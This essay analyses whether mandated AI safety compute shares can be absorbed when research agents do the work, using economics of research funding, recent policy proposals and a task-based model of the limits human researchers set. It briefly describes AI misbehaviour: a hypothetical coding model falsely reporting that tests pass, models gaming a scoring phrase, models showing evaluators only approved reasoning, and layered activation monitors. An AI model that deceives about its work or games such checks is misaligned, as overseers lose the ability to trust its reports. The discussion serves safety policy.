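# Can mandated AI safety research absorb the labor of AI agents?

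## What a safety share paid in AI agents is, and what it means to absorb it

A safety share is a fixed fraction of an AI developer's compute, money or research effort that must go to safety research. A law might impose it, or a developer might pledge it. Until recently, a developer could meet such a share only by hiring people and giving them machines for their experiments. Now it can spend much of the share on research agents, AI systems that propose, run and write up experiments over many steps with little human input. Running an agent takes inference compute, the computing power used to run trained models rather than to train them.

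Suppose a rule requires a developer to spend a quarter of its compute on safety, as some proposals would. The developer employs a few hundred people who can tell good alignment research from bad, and a quarter of its compute can run tens of thousands of agents. The developer can easily start that many agents, but it is much less clear whether it would get a matching amount of safety research or a great many reports that nobody has time to read. Agents also need no recruiting and have no morale to maintain, so a company that cared little for the rule might easily keep them busy on work of no value.

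"A few hundred" is a generous guess for one company. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, an article on automated safety research, estimates that about 100 full-time researchers were thinking seriously about catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model, and that the number had grown sixfold by 2025, which makes about 600 people in the whole field.

Many of them work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what its user wants. Alignment concerns a system's motives, so an aligned system can still lack the ability to succeed, and it can faithfully help a criminal. Alignment research includes both work on solving this problem and work on finding out how far a given model falls short. Models already do parts of this research. Transformer reports that current models, given a description of an experiment and some human supervision,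 can write the code, run it and plot the results. Anthropic has also built agents that audit other models.

### Absorptive capacity

In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) defined the term as a firm's ability to recognize the value of new outside information, assimilate it and put it to commercial use. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm's people already know, because people remember new things by tying them to concepts they already have. Someone who lacks those concepts may take in a fact and still be unable to use it. In one experiment they cite, students who already knew Pascal learned the programming language LISP much more effectively than students learning it as their first language, in part because they better understood what the various programming concepts meant.

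A firm's absorptive capacity depends on more than its employees' individual capacities, because information also has to reach the people who can use it. Some firms rely on "gatekeepers", who follow outside developments and explain them to everyone else. Cohen and Levinthal doubted that a handful of gatekeepers is enough. The gatekeepers' colleagues need a fair amount of background themselves, and when a field changes fast and nobody can predict where a finding will matter, a firm does better to expose many people to it. They also pointed to research showing that firms that do their own R&D are better at using other people's, so absorptive capacity is partly a by-product of doing R&D.

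To a lab's staff, the output of the lab's own agents looks rather like outside information, because the staff did not run the experiments and have to learn from a write-up what happened. A few senior researchers who read everything the agents produce would be gatekeepers, with the weakness just described. The point about by-products is more troubling, because if people learn to judge alignment research by doing it, a lab that hands that work to agents may end up with fewer people who can judge it. This is an analogy. Cohen and Levinthal wrote about firms staffed by humans, so their paper is not evidence about agents.

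Writers on foreign aid use "absorptive capacity" more loosely, for a quantity. *Aid Absorption* (Haider, 2018), a review of that literature, defines it as a country's ability to use additional aid without marked inefficiency or harmful side effects. A country reaches its limit when it can no longer spend additional aid efficiently and returns diminish. In AI, absorptive capacity is the amount of added research labor or output that an organization can turn into results it understands, trusts and uses. This definition takes the idea of an amount from the aid literature and the requirement of understanding from Cohen and Levinthal.

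*Aid Project Proliferation and Absorptive Capacity*, a working paper on foreign aid, models each aid project as a small production process with two inputs, the donor's aid and some resource of the recipient's. The process has two outputs, development and "throughput", meaning the private benefits people get from carrying out projects at all, which range from kickbacks to career rewards for getting money disbursed. The model also describes a safety share fairly well if agents replace the donor's aid and researchers' time replaces the recipient's resource. It includes the possibility that someone gains from projects that achieve nothing.

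None of this shows that a particular institution has reached its limit, which has to be measured. When the US government proposed giving a few well-governed poor countries upwards of $250–300 million a year each, Clemens and Radelet, in *The Millennium Challenge Account*, looked at 40 years of development assistance and thought the amount of money alone was unlikely to overwhelm most of them.

### When research money outruns people

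Research budgets ran into a shortage of people before there were AI agents. Most R&D spending goes to salaries, and the supply of scientists responds only weakly to pay. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) concluded that when the US government funds more R&D, a significant part of the new money just raises scientists' wages. He estimated that conventional measures of how well R&D policy works may be 30 to 50 percent too high for this reason.

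Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, reduced the point to an identity. If scientists and engineers are the only input, then

E = N × w

where E is spending on research, N the number of researchers and w their average wage. A government can double E and leave N exactly where it was, provided that w doubles. The real cases are milder. During the defense build-up of 1980 to 1984, federal R&D spending rose by 11 percent as a fraction of GDP, and Goolsbee's estimates, as Romer reports them, imply that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2 percent and aeronautical engineers' by 5 percent.

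More recent evidence supports this. *Defensive Hiring*, a study of US patents from 1970 to 2019, estimates that a 1 percent rise in the average market value of a field's patents attracts only 0.14 percent more inventors to it. The response fell from 0.17 percent before 1995 to 0.07 percent after. This measures how readily people enter a field when its rewards improve, which matters for safety research because much of its staff would have to come from other parts of AI.

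The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, is a bigger and messier example. Its budget grew from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. After inflation, that was an increase of 66 percent by the price index for biomedical research, or 76 percent by consumer prices. The growth then stopped, and by 2007 the budget had lost 10.9 percent of its real value on the biomedical index, according to *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009). *Research Funding*, an editorial on how the NIH allocates grants, puts the loss of buying power between 2003 and 2015 at 25 percent.

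The interesting part is where the money went inside the labs. A principal investigator runs a biomedical lab, and postdocs (researchers who have recently finished a doctorate) do much of the hands-on work with graduate students. Freeman and Van Reenen found that the number of postdocs rose rapidly during the doubling while the number of principal investigators barely changed. Another count in the same chapter is less stark, with 18 percent more postdocs and 13 percent more senior faculty, so the imbalance depends somewhat on whom one counts. Their figures for new grant proposals show both the surge and what came after it:

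| New NIH grant proposals | 1997 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 14,814 | 18,738 | 22,150 |
| Awards | 3,476 | 4,526 | 3,612 |
| Success rate | 23.5% | 24.2% | 16.3% |
| Success rate at first submission | 18.7% | 17.0% | 7.9% |
| Average award | $217,348 | $345,426 | $359,911 |

Between 1997 and 2003, the number of awards grew by 30 percent and the average award by 59 percent (before inflation), so more of the growth went into larger grants than into additional ones. After 2003, the number of awards fell but researchers kept submitting proposals, partly because those who feared for their labs applied more often. Reviewers had to read more proposals even though fewer were funded, and the NIH complained that its peer review system was overburdened.

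Sachs, in *Is the NIH Budget Saturated?*, looked for a jump in productivity to match the doubling of the NIH budget, but found that publications from US biomedical labs had only kept growing at their steady rate. Freeman and Van Reenen also cite a comparison of scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant with those who narrowly missed one, which found that a grant had only a small effect on how much they published. They acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without the doubling, and that counting papers misses any gain in quality. Twenty years after the doubling ended, Sampat (2023), in *Doubling Down*, called its effects "mixed, at best" and described the pressure on the agency to spend the money quickly.

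*The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) examined all the significant postwar changes in the R&D appropriations of five federal agencies and found that increases outside defense led to more innovation and, in the long run, higher business productivity. The trouble at the NIH is therefore not a case against research money in general. It had a lot to do with the speed of the change. Costs rise more than proportionately when an institution expands quickly, and *Be Careful What You Wish For*, in Issues in Science and Technology, attributes the worst damage to the sudden stop, which stranded the young people who had trained during the boom. That damage has no counterpart with AI agents, because a company can switch off ten thousand of them without ending anyone's career.

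### What agents change

Romer considered the objection that research also uses things that are easy to buy more of, such as computers. He gave it little weight because salaries made up most of R&D spending, and equipment accounted for only 5 to 7 percent of research spending at universities.

Research agents reverse this, because a company with enough compute can now buy more labor. In Romer's identity, N can rise nearly in step with E. The number of people who decide what the agents should work on and whether to believe their results does not rise with N, so those people become the scarce resource. If 300 researchers oversee 30,000 agents, and each agent finishes one project a week, a researcher with a 40-hour week has 24 minutes for each project.

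Other agents could surely do some of the checking, but how much is one of the main points in dispute. Transformer describes a study that found language models tend to rate their own actions as safer and more correct than they are. The alignment researchers Transformer interviewed knew of no public benchmark for whether a model is fit to do safety research on its own. For now, then, humans have to do some of the checking.

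### Specification, supervision and verification

The human work has three parts, and a small made-up project shows how they differ. In it, a coding model sometimes tells its user that all the tests pass when it never ran them, and a lab wants an agent to find a training change that makes this rarer.

Specification is deciding what the project should find out or improve, and what would count as success. In a project to reduce a model's false reports about tests, someone has to define a false report, including whether it counts if the model writes "this should work" without having run anything. They also have to decide how far the rate must fall and what must not get worse along the way. A model that refused to discuss tests at all would never make a false report about them, so the person who writes the goal should rule that out before the agent tries it.

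Supervision means following the project while it runs and correcting it. Halfway through, a researcher who reads the logs might notice that the agent has discarded a fifth of the test conversations as malformed, and that the model lied in most of them. This takes about an hour to fix if the researcher spots it on the second day, but it ruins the project if no one spots it until the end.

Then the agent reports that false claims have fallen from 30 percent to 4 percent. Verification means establishing that this result is correct and that the write-up interprets it correctly. Checking the result is fairly mechanical and involves rerunning the experiment on conversations the agent never had access to. Checking the interpretation takes thought, because the model may have become more honest about its work, or it may have learned to avoid the exact phrase that the scoring script counts.

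The same people tend to do all three jobs, since anyone who understands a problem well enough to set a good goal is also the right person to read the logs. But agents may not relieve them of each job equally, because repeating an experiment is easier to hand over than deciding what counts as a lie.

The human time needed for verification depends heavily on the task. A task is crisp if a clear test settles whether it succeeded and experts agree on the test. Lowering the rate of false reports on a fixed set of conversations is crisp. A task is fuzzy if it has no clear success criteria and competent judges may disagree about the outcome, as when deciding whether a model is now honest, or safe enough to release. The boundary is not sharp, since a crisp measurement often depends on a fuzzy decision someone made when specifying the project. Transformer places alignment research mostly on the fuzzy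 side because it lacks clear correct answers to check against, and because a model that detects a test could show its evaluators only the reasoning they would approve of. An agent's record on crisp tasks is therefore a poor guide to how much of a safety share a company could usefully give it.

Crisp tasks also make compliance theater easy, meaning activity that satisfies a rule on paper without serving its purpose. A developer required to devote a quarter of its compute to safety could comply by running agents continuously on measurable but unimportant problems and reporting the hours.

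## Proposals and pledges to reserve a share for safety

The quarter in that example comes from *How to pace the US frontier*, a list of policy proposals that the AI Futures Project published in August 2026. A week earlier, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI development, and the list proposes policies that would do so. A group of forecasters spent most of a week on the list, and they describe its ideas as tentative.

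### The AI Futures Project's floor

The group uses "pacing" to mean controlling when companies build AI systems above a given level of ability. One of its four options for doing this restricts how companies use their compute. A company would have to use at least 70 percent of its compute to run models for outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that it publishes. This would leave at most 5 percent for capabilities research, the work of making models more able, including both training and experiments. The group offers these percentages as examples.

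The main aim of this plan is to take compute away from capabilities research, and the safety floor is almost a by-product. The group names two uses for the freed compute, earning money from customers and working on the risks of the models. It does not estimate how much compute safety researchers could use well, so the 25 percent figure is not evidence that they could use that much.

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its research and development compute in the week of July 13–20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Under the AI Futures Project's split, 70 percent of a company's compute serves customers and 25 percent goes to safety, so safety gets 83 percent of the compute that isn't serving customers. If that July week was typical, safety's share of Anthropic's research compute would have to grow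 about fourteenfold to match that split.

Enforcing such a floor would normally require a test of what counts as safety research. The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could apply one, because a company knows far more about its own work than the regulator does and most research mixes safety with other aims. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell.

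The group proposes replacing the test with a publication requirement. A company would have to publish the results of everything it runs on its safety compute and, by default, the code. Suppose it spends $50 million of that compute on finding a faster way to train models. If it could keep the method secret, it might gain months on its rivals. Because it has to publish, its rivals get the method without paying for it. An auditor only has to check that the company published the work, which is much easier than deciding what the work was for. The company would still have some incentive to do such work, because it knows its own results first and would keep a head start if it published slowly.

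Requiring a company to publish everything would damage the research, because the company might keep its production code and best algorithms out of its safety experiments and so study models unlike the ones it sells. The group therefore allows some exceptions agreed in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, and lets researchers ask third-party auditors for more. The auditors would see the complete records and insist that the company publish any progress in capabilities. The group also considers a version without publication to be a competitive alternative. In that version, auditors check that the compute goes to safety research and estimate how much the company would gain from any capabilities insights, a difficult judgment that publication avoids.

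Publication also lets more people read the work. A good result that nobody inside the company had time for might find a reader at a university or a rival lab. But the rule doesn't require anyone to read anything, and Transformer estimated that the whole field had about 600 people. If several companies each published what agents can produce with a quarter of their compute, the same 600 people would be the readers for all of it, often with parts of the code missing. The auditors look only for hidden capabilities progress, which they can do without deciding whether a safety finding is true.

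A company could also meet the floor by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits. A nonprofit with no model to sell has less reason to pass off capabilities work as safety. The donations would most help nonprofits whose researchers have good questions but can't afford the experiments. But donated compute doesn't cover salaries. A nonprofit with 20 researchers and enough donated compute for 2,000 agents has a hundred agents per researcher, the same ratio as the made-up lab whose researchers had 24 minutes for each project.

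### The gradual rise as a test of absorption

The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a floor of about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm even if companies in effect spent all of it on capabilities. The rules would then be adjusted until the arrangement seemed to produce safety progress without too much capabilities progress, and the floor would rise to something like 25 percent only after that. This caution makes sense because the group, when modeling the full floor, assumes that the safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would, which doubles the effective allowance for capabilities.

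This schedule would also test how much labor safety research can absorb. Suppose that at 5 percent a company's published work contains 20 findings a year that outside researchers confirm and use, and the regulator then doubles the floor to 10 percent. If the count rises to nearly 40, the people involved are keeping up. If it rises to only 24, the second five points added 4 findings, compared with 20 from the first five, and going on to 25 percent would probably add very little. The regulator could then stop at 10 percent, which a law with one fixed percentage would not allow.

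The group does not present the rise as a test of this kind. It worries that safety compute could leak into capabilities, and treats the early period as time to get the publication rules right. It recommends a pilot floor of 5 to 20 percent, partly for its direct benefits and partly to work out the details of those rules.

If the results at 10 percent were disappointing, a regulator following the group's plan would suspect the publication rules, perhaps because they had scared companies away from the most relevant experiments. But a shortage of people to read the research would also make the results disappointing, and loosening the rules would not fix that. To identify the cause, the regulator would have to ask how many finished projects no human had yet examined.

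It would also need a measure of safety progress. For capabilities, the group suggests a single score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, but it names no equivalent for safety. Counting papers won't work, just as it didn't at the NIH. The regulator could instead have outsiders rerun a random sample of the results and could check whether any developer changed anything because of them.

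Improvements in the agents would complicate the comparison. If a stronger model arrives between the two steps, the number of findings could rise even though people's capacity to check them hasn't changed much. It would help to raise the floor at some companies before others, and to record how many people worked on safety at each step. If a company hired fifty researchers between the steps, the comparison would not isolate the effect of the higher floor.

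Some people who take pacing seriously would prefer not to have a standing share. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) proposes setting thresholds for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. The government would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research toward making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI, but only if AI crossed a threshold. The paper favors policies that sacrifice little if the danger never arrives, and a permanent 25 percent floor clearly isn't one. But if the government waits, the resources would arrive all at once, which would make them harder to absorb. The NIH's experience is a reason to avoid that, and a small early floor would at least give people practice.

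### Senator Becker's bill

In October 2026, Democratic State Senator Josh Becker planned to introduce the Frontier AI Safety Act, which would require major AI developers to dedicate a percentage of their research to safety, report those investments publicly and undergo independent verification, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI*.

KALW gives no percentage and no definition of what would count. The bill's status is also unclear, since KALW reports in its headline that Becker is about to introduce it and in the article that he is already introducing it. No bill text that would settle these points seems to be public. Becker may not have settled them himself, since he was hosting a forum with AI experts that same week on what safety research exists and where the gaps are.

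The way of counting probably matters more than the percentage. Take a made-up developer that spends $10 billion a year on research, of which $8 billion goes on compute and $2 billion on 2,000 researchers. It also runs 38,000 agents. A 10 percent rule could mean very different things to it:

| What the rule counts | What 10 percent requires | Fewest researchers needed to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 200 people | 200 |
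| Compute | $800 million of computing | Almost none |
| Money | $1 billion of spending of any kind | Almost none |
| Research labor, including agents | 4,000 people or agents | Almost none |

Only the first version forces the developer to put people on safety, but it also brings back the hiring problem that Goolsbee and Romer described. The other versions avoid that problem by letting the developer buy agents instead, but they don't provide people to read the agents' work. A rule could set separate minimums for compute and staff, which would be clumsier but would pair the agents with people who have to review their work.

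KALW's description uses the word "investments", which may mean that money is what counts, but one word in a short news item is weak evidence. If money is what counts, a verifier could confirm the full $1 billion from invoices and payroll without reading any of the research. The AI Futures Project's rule would at least make the research public. If Becker wants the verifiers to judge the quality of the research, they will need the same scarce people as the labs.

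### What Anthropic changed on its own

Anthropic has shifted resources toward safety without committing to a percentage. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI companies should slow down enough to get through the coming period safely, though he thinks a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable. He proposed five principles for legislation, including risk assessments and outside evaluators with access like an employee's, but no fixed share for safety.

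Anthropic's own steps mostly involve reassigning staff. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards before the essay appeared on November 30. They came mainly from pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model; reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for doing well; and inference. More than 100 others were to follow, including some senior technical leaders. Anthropic also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027.

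This is the most useful kind of input for absorption because it adds people who can read the agents' work. In the made-up lab, another 100 researchers would raise the time researchers have for each agent project from 24 minutes to 32. Anthropic can also reassign its own staff without having to outbid other employers. The gain for alignment research is smaller than the headcount suggests, since many of these people will work on security, and an engineer who knows how to train models quickly still has to learn what a convincing alignment result looks like. If Cohen and Levinthal are right, such engineers should learn this faster than most people.

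The security work suggests that a lab can absorb a very large amount of output. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. According to Mathur, Amodei considered that number typical of AI-driven vulnerability searches across the industry. The count is Anthropic's own and may treat trivial and grave issues alike, but if it is right, people and AI together got through thousands of findings in a short time. Security flaws suit this treatment because an engineer can usually check that a flaw exists and that the repair closes it. A lab may not be able to handle 18,000 findings about a model's honesty in the same way.

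Anthropic will also wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report on the essay, Anthropic will still use the model for security and safety research during the wait, once it has confirmed that internal use is safe. Amodei wants a law requiring a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. As a separate option, the AI Futures Project suggests about nine months.

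The wait works like a safety share measured in time, because safety researchers get the strongest agents two weeks before capabilities researchers do. Anthropic released models on September 22 and November 9, about seven weeks apart. If it finished a frontier model every seven weeks, a 14-day wait would keep the newest one out of capabilities research a little under 30 percent of the time, and a 60-day wait would keep it out all the time. This is only an illustration, since release dates are a rough guide to when training ends.

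Anthropic doesn't have to run any particular amount of safety research during those two weeks. That may be for the best, because two weeks is little time to specify good projects for an unfamiliar model, let alone read the results. Mynavi News reports that the wait is also meant to let human researchers examine the new model's properties. Their attention is scarce, and the rule protects it without giving them more reports to read.

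Outsiders would have trouble checking any of this. In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentator who works with coding agents every day objects that Anthropic itself draws the line between safety and capabilities work, and that Amodei does not promise a public log of which jobs used the new model. Embedded evaluators might be able to check. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi is glad that the labs let evaluators in but finds that they get less access than employees, partly because the labs have intellectual property to protect. A 14-day wait also requires separating safety work from capabilities work, which the AI Futures Project designed its publication rule to avoid.

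### Safety work that needs much compute and few people

Safety work can use a great deal of compute without producing much to read, which is the best reply to the worry raised so far, that agents write more than people can read. The AI Futures Project notes that some safety work needs a lot of compute, either beforehand, for the science needed to solve a problem, or while models are running, for better monitoring.

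OpenAI's monitoring is a working example. In August 2026 the company said it had temporarily slowed its scaling (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*). For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning on models it intended to deploy while it hardened its research environments and extended its monitoring. The new monitoring adds about 20 percent to compute, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*.

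Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación*, a Spanish explainer, explains that this 20 percent is extra compute on top of the inference being monitored, and that it varies a lot with the workload. It is easy to misread as a fifth of OpenAI's chips, budget or researchers, but it is unrelated to the 20 percent of compute that OpenAI pledged in 2023.

The monitoring begins with detectors that need little computation and examine a model's internal activity as it produces each token, a word or piece of a word. These pass anything suspicious to specialized AI agents, and then to more powerful ones if necessary. OpenAI requires this monitoring during reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for every model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol, and whenever anyone runs its stronger model, Astra. Machines therefore do most of the reading, so people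 don't need to read a report on every conversation. People still have to build the detectors, test what they miss and deal with the serious alarms.

Monitoring could fill much of a safety floor. Suppose a company under the AI Futures Project's rule used 70 percent of its compute to serve customers, and monitoring all of that traffic took 20 percent as much compute as serving it. Monitoring would then use 14 percent of the company's compute, more than half of the 25 percent floor, and require hardly any new researchers. OpenAI has not said it would monitor all its customers' traffic this way, and lighter checks would be enough for much of it. Still, a company could devote a large share of its compute to safety without producing many research papers.

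Big experiments could take up much of the rest. Suppose a lab wants to know whether removing certain examples from the pre-training data makes a model less likely to cheat on tests. The most direct test is to train the model with and without the examples and compare the results. If the two runs together cost $20 million, ten people might spend a month, or about 1,600 hours, studying the results. The same $20 million would pay for 40,000 agent projects at $500 each, and reading each for 24 minutes would take 16,000 hours in total. These prices are invented, but the tenfold difference in reading time leaves some room for error. There is already demand for such experiments, since Anthropic is revising its pre-training data and reinforcement learning environments to improve alignment.

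This reply rebuts the simplest version of the worry, that a quarter of a company's compute must be more than its safety researchers could ever use. It is less useful to someone writing a law, who would have to decide whether monitoring counts toward the required share. Monitoring protects the models a company has now, but running a monitor is not research, and OpenAI was doing it before any law required it. If existing monitoring counted, a developer could meet half the requirement by relabeling what it already did, and if it didn't, the developer would have to meet the whole requirement with research.

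This work is also hard to publish. A monitor's output consists partly of private conversations, and fully explaining how the monitor works would help people evade it. Pre-training experiments are most informative when they use a company's real data and production code, which are what it least wants to show its rivals. Agents' work on small public models has neither problem. A developer choosing the easiest way to comply would therefore have a reason to spend on agents instead of large experiments, even where the experiments would teach it more. Auditors could correct for this by allowing generous redactions for large experiments, but then they would have to judge which experiments deserved them.

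## How a fixed number of researchers limits what more agents can add

Monitoring and large experiments could take up part of a safety share. The rest would go to agents that do research and report results, and the same number of people would have to keep up with them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models whether AI progress could keep accelerating without new chips or new researchers. The model can also be used to work out how much agents would add to safety research, because a developer that meets its safety share with agents adds machine labor while its staff stays the same size.

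### Research as a set of tasks

The standard economic model of research measures all research labor on one scale, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli points out that some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The paper avoids this by dividing research into a large number of tasks that all contribute to the result and only partly make up for one another. Four quantities determine how much research comes out:

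- α is the share of the tasks that AI can do. Only people can do the rest.
- L is the number of human researchers.
- X is the amount of agent labor, in researcher-equivalents. One unit does as much as one person on the tasks AI can do.
- σ, a number between 0 and 1, describes how well more work on one task makes up for less work on another. If σ is near 0, it hardly helps at all. If σ is higher, a team with nobody to pick the right experiment can partly make up for that by running twenty.

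X measures work, so it can differ from the number of agents. If an agent does half as much as a person on the tasks it can do, 10,000 agents give an X of 5,000.

The developer assigns people and agents so as to get the most research out of them. Once agents are plentiful, all the people work on the tasks that agents can't do. Research output R, measured as the number of human researchers who would produce the same amount on their own, is then

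R = [α^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Agents are "plentiful" when α is at most X/(L + X). With fewer agents, people also do some of the tasks AI can do, and R = L + X.

Because σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, and the term with X in it shrinks as X grows. With unlimited agents it vanishes. What remains is the human ceiling, the most research that L people can support however many agents they have:

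human ceiling = L × (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

The formula for R is much friendlier at σ = 0.5, where it becomes

R = 1 / (α²/X + (1−α)²/L)

Suppose a lab has 100 researchers, and its agents can do 80 percent of the tasks. Up to an X of 400, each unit of agent labor adds one researcher's worth of output. After that the returns fall quickly:

| Agent labor (X) | Research output (R) | Gain from one more unit of agent labor | Gain from one more researcher |
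|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 962 | 0.59 | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | 2,155 | 0.03 | 19 |
| 100,000 | 2,461 | 0.0004 | 24 |
| Unlimited | 2,500 | 0 | 25 |

Going from 10,000 to 100,000 units of agent labor raises output by 14 percent. The lab could get the same increase by hiring 17 people.

A developer that meets its safety share with agents raises only X. In this example, it could report to the regulator a tenfold increase in safety labor while producing a seventh more research.

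### How high the ceiling is

As σ approaches 0, the exponent in the ceiling approaches −1, and the ceiling becomes L/(1−α). This is Amdahl's law. If a fifth of a program has to run one step at a time, no number of processors can make it more than five times as fast. Likewise, if people have to do a fifth of the research and nothing can substitute for their work, 100 people can never produce more than 500 people's worth of research.

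The ceiling rises steeply with σ. Tadepalli uses σ = 0.61 as a baseline, with a range from 0 to 0.83. For the same lab, with α still at 0.8, those values give:

| σ | Human ceiling | Output with X = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 500 | 500 |
| 0.5 | 2,500 | 2,155 |
| 0.61 | About 6,200 | About 3,250 |
| 0.83 | About 1.3 million | About 5,400 |

The ceiling could be 5 times L, 62 times L, or, at σ = 0.83, so high that the lab would run out of compute long before coming near it. Output with a given number of agents varies less, because it can never exceed L + X, which here is 10,100.

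It is not known which row is right. Tadepalli writes that no estimate of σ exists and borrows 0.61 from GATE, a model of AI automation by the research group Epoch AI. Economists have estimated a related quantity, how easily the compute used for training and experiments replaces research staff. Tadepalli cites two estimates by Whitfill and Wu, who got 2.58 when they counted all research compute and roughly zero when they counted only experiments at the largest scale. If σ itself were 1 or more, there would be no ceiling.

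These figures are for AI research in general, and alignment research could easily have a lower σ. A capabilities team that lacks judgment can try a thousand variations and keep the one with the best score. But an alignment team that can't tell whether a model is honest or has merely learned to pass the test won't find out by repeating the test. This is a reason to expect a lower σ, but it doesn't tell us how much lower, so the factor of 62 is a poor guide to alignment work.

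The value of α is uncertain too. In September 2026 Anthropic published measurements of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26 percent of the work, meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. It leads or collaborates on more than 90 percent, and does none of the measured work fully autonomously. With σ = 0.5, one could defend an α of 26 percent, which puts the ceiling at 1.8 times L, an α of 90 percent, which puts it at 100 times L, or an α of zero, which puts it at L.

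Safety work probably has a lower α than average. Anthropic says some safety research relies more on human expertise than on computing power, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026). Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, argues that automation favors capabilities research because it is easier to score, while alignment raises conceptual questions that capabilities research can skip. One example is how a system should behave when two people it answers to give it conflicting instructions. Some parts of alignment, such as methods for reading a model's internal activity, do have benchmarks, so α surely varies a lot across safety topics.

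According to The Decoder, Anthropic has described a possible future in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. With σ = 0.5, even unlimited agents would have to do 90 percent of the tasks for 100 people to match the work of 10,000, and about 97 percent to match that of 100,000. Under Amdahl's law, those shares rise to 99 and 99.9 percent. The same article applies Amdahl's law to Anthropic today, where human code review has already become the new bottleneck.

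### Duplicated work

R measures research effort, and the speed of progress grows more slowly than R when projects repeat each other. Tadepalli models this speed as proportional to R^λ, where λ is above 0 and at most 1, with a separate term for ideas getting harder to find. Doubling R doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but increases it by only 41 percent if λ is 0.5.

Suppose a lab assigns thousands of agents to reduce a coding model's false reports about its tests. Many will try the same few fixes. Some repetition helps confirm that a fix works, but the fortieth agent to find this adds very little.

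This loss adds to the limit set by the shortage of people. In the example with 100 researchers, going from 1,000 to 10,000 units of agent labor multiplies output by 2.2. If λ is 0.5, progress becomes only 1.5 times as fast. The 0.5 is an illustration, because the paper's data don't allow a separate estimate of λ.

Agents may duplicate each other's work more than people do, since copies of one model start with the same knowledge and probably tend toward the same ideas. But ten thousand agents can all search a shared log of past attempts before they start, which that many scientists would never do. A lab could change λ quite a bit through how it assigns work.

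Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that AI progress speeds up much less than the researchers do. The author guesses that staff would have to work about five times as fast to double the speed of progress. Anthropic's estimate implied that doubling it would take a much larger speedup, which the author takes to be about 40 times and finds hard to believe. Both figures are for AI progress in general, and they describe making people faster, which is different from adding copies of an agent that work in parallel.

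Part of that loss presumably comes from experiments, which take compute and time however fast the researchers think. Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute for experiments, but a developer with a safety share has to account for it, because the agents and their experiments draw on the same compute. If the developer uses the whole share to run agents, the agents will have no compute left to test their ideas.

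### The hours it takes to check

The model also leaves out the work of checking results. One could count checking among the tasks that only people can do, but when σ is above 0, the formula would let extra work of other kinds make up for too little checking. That is reasonable for choosing experiments, where trying everything can crudely replace good taste. It is much less reasonable for checking results, because running more experiments does little to show that someone interpreted the first one correctly.

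Checking therefore needs a calculation of its own:

projects absorbed per week = people × review hours per person ÷ hours per project

If 100 people each spend 20 hours a week on review and each project takes 5 hours to review, they can absorb 400 projects a week. Their remaining hours go to specification, supervision and the rest of their work.

If each agent finishes one project a week, 400 agents produce as much as the researchers can read. With 10,000 agents, 9,600 projects go unread each week, or about half a million in a year. Under the human ceiling, output keeps rising slowly as agents are added, but here the 401st project each week adds nothing until a researcher has time to read it.

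Too many projects can even reduce the number that people absorb. Reviewers have to decide which 400 of the 10,000 to read, and if they glance at each for three minutes, that takes 500 hours a week. That leaves 1,500 hours for review, enough for 300 projects. At 40,000 projects a week, glancing at them all would leave no time for review. The NIH's reviewers had a milder version of this problem when proposals kept arriving after the money had stopped growing.

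### Anthropic's 30,000 agents

These numbers are plausible. Mint reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. They did all kinds of research and engineering, and only some of it was safety work.

Anthropic did not say how many of the agents worked on safety, but it published safety's share of compute. In its sample week in July, safety received 12 percent of the compute for research that AI carried out, twice its share of all AI research and development compute. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI* reports that Anthropic considers these figures conservative, because it counted work as capabilities work if it helped safety and capabilities equally.

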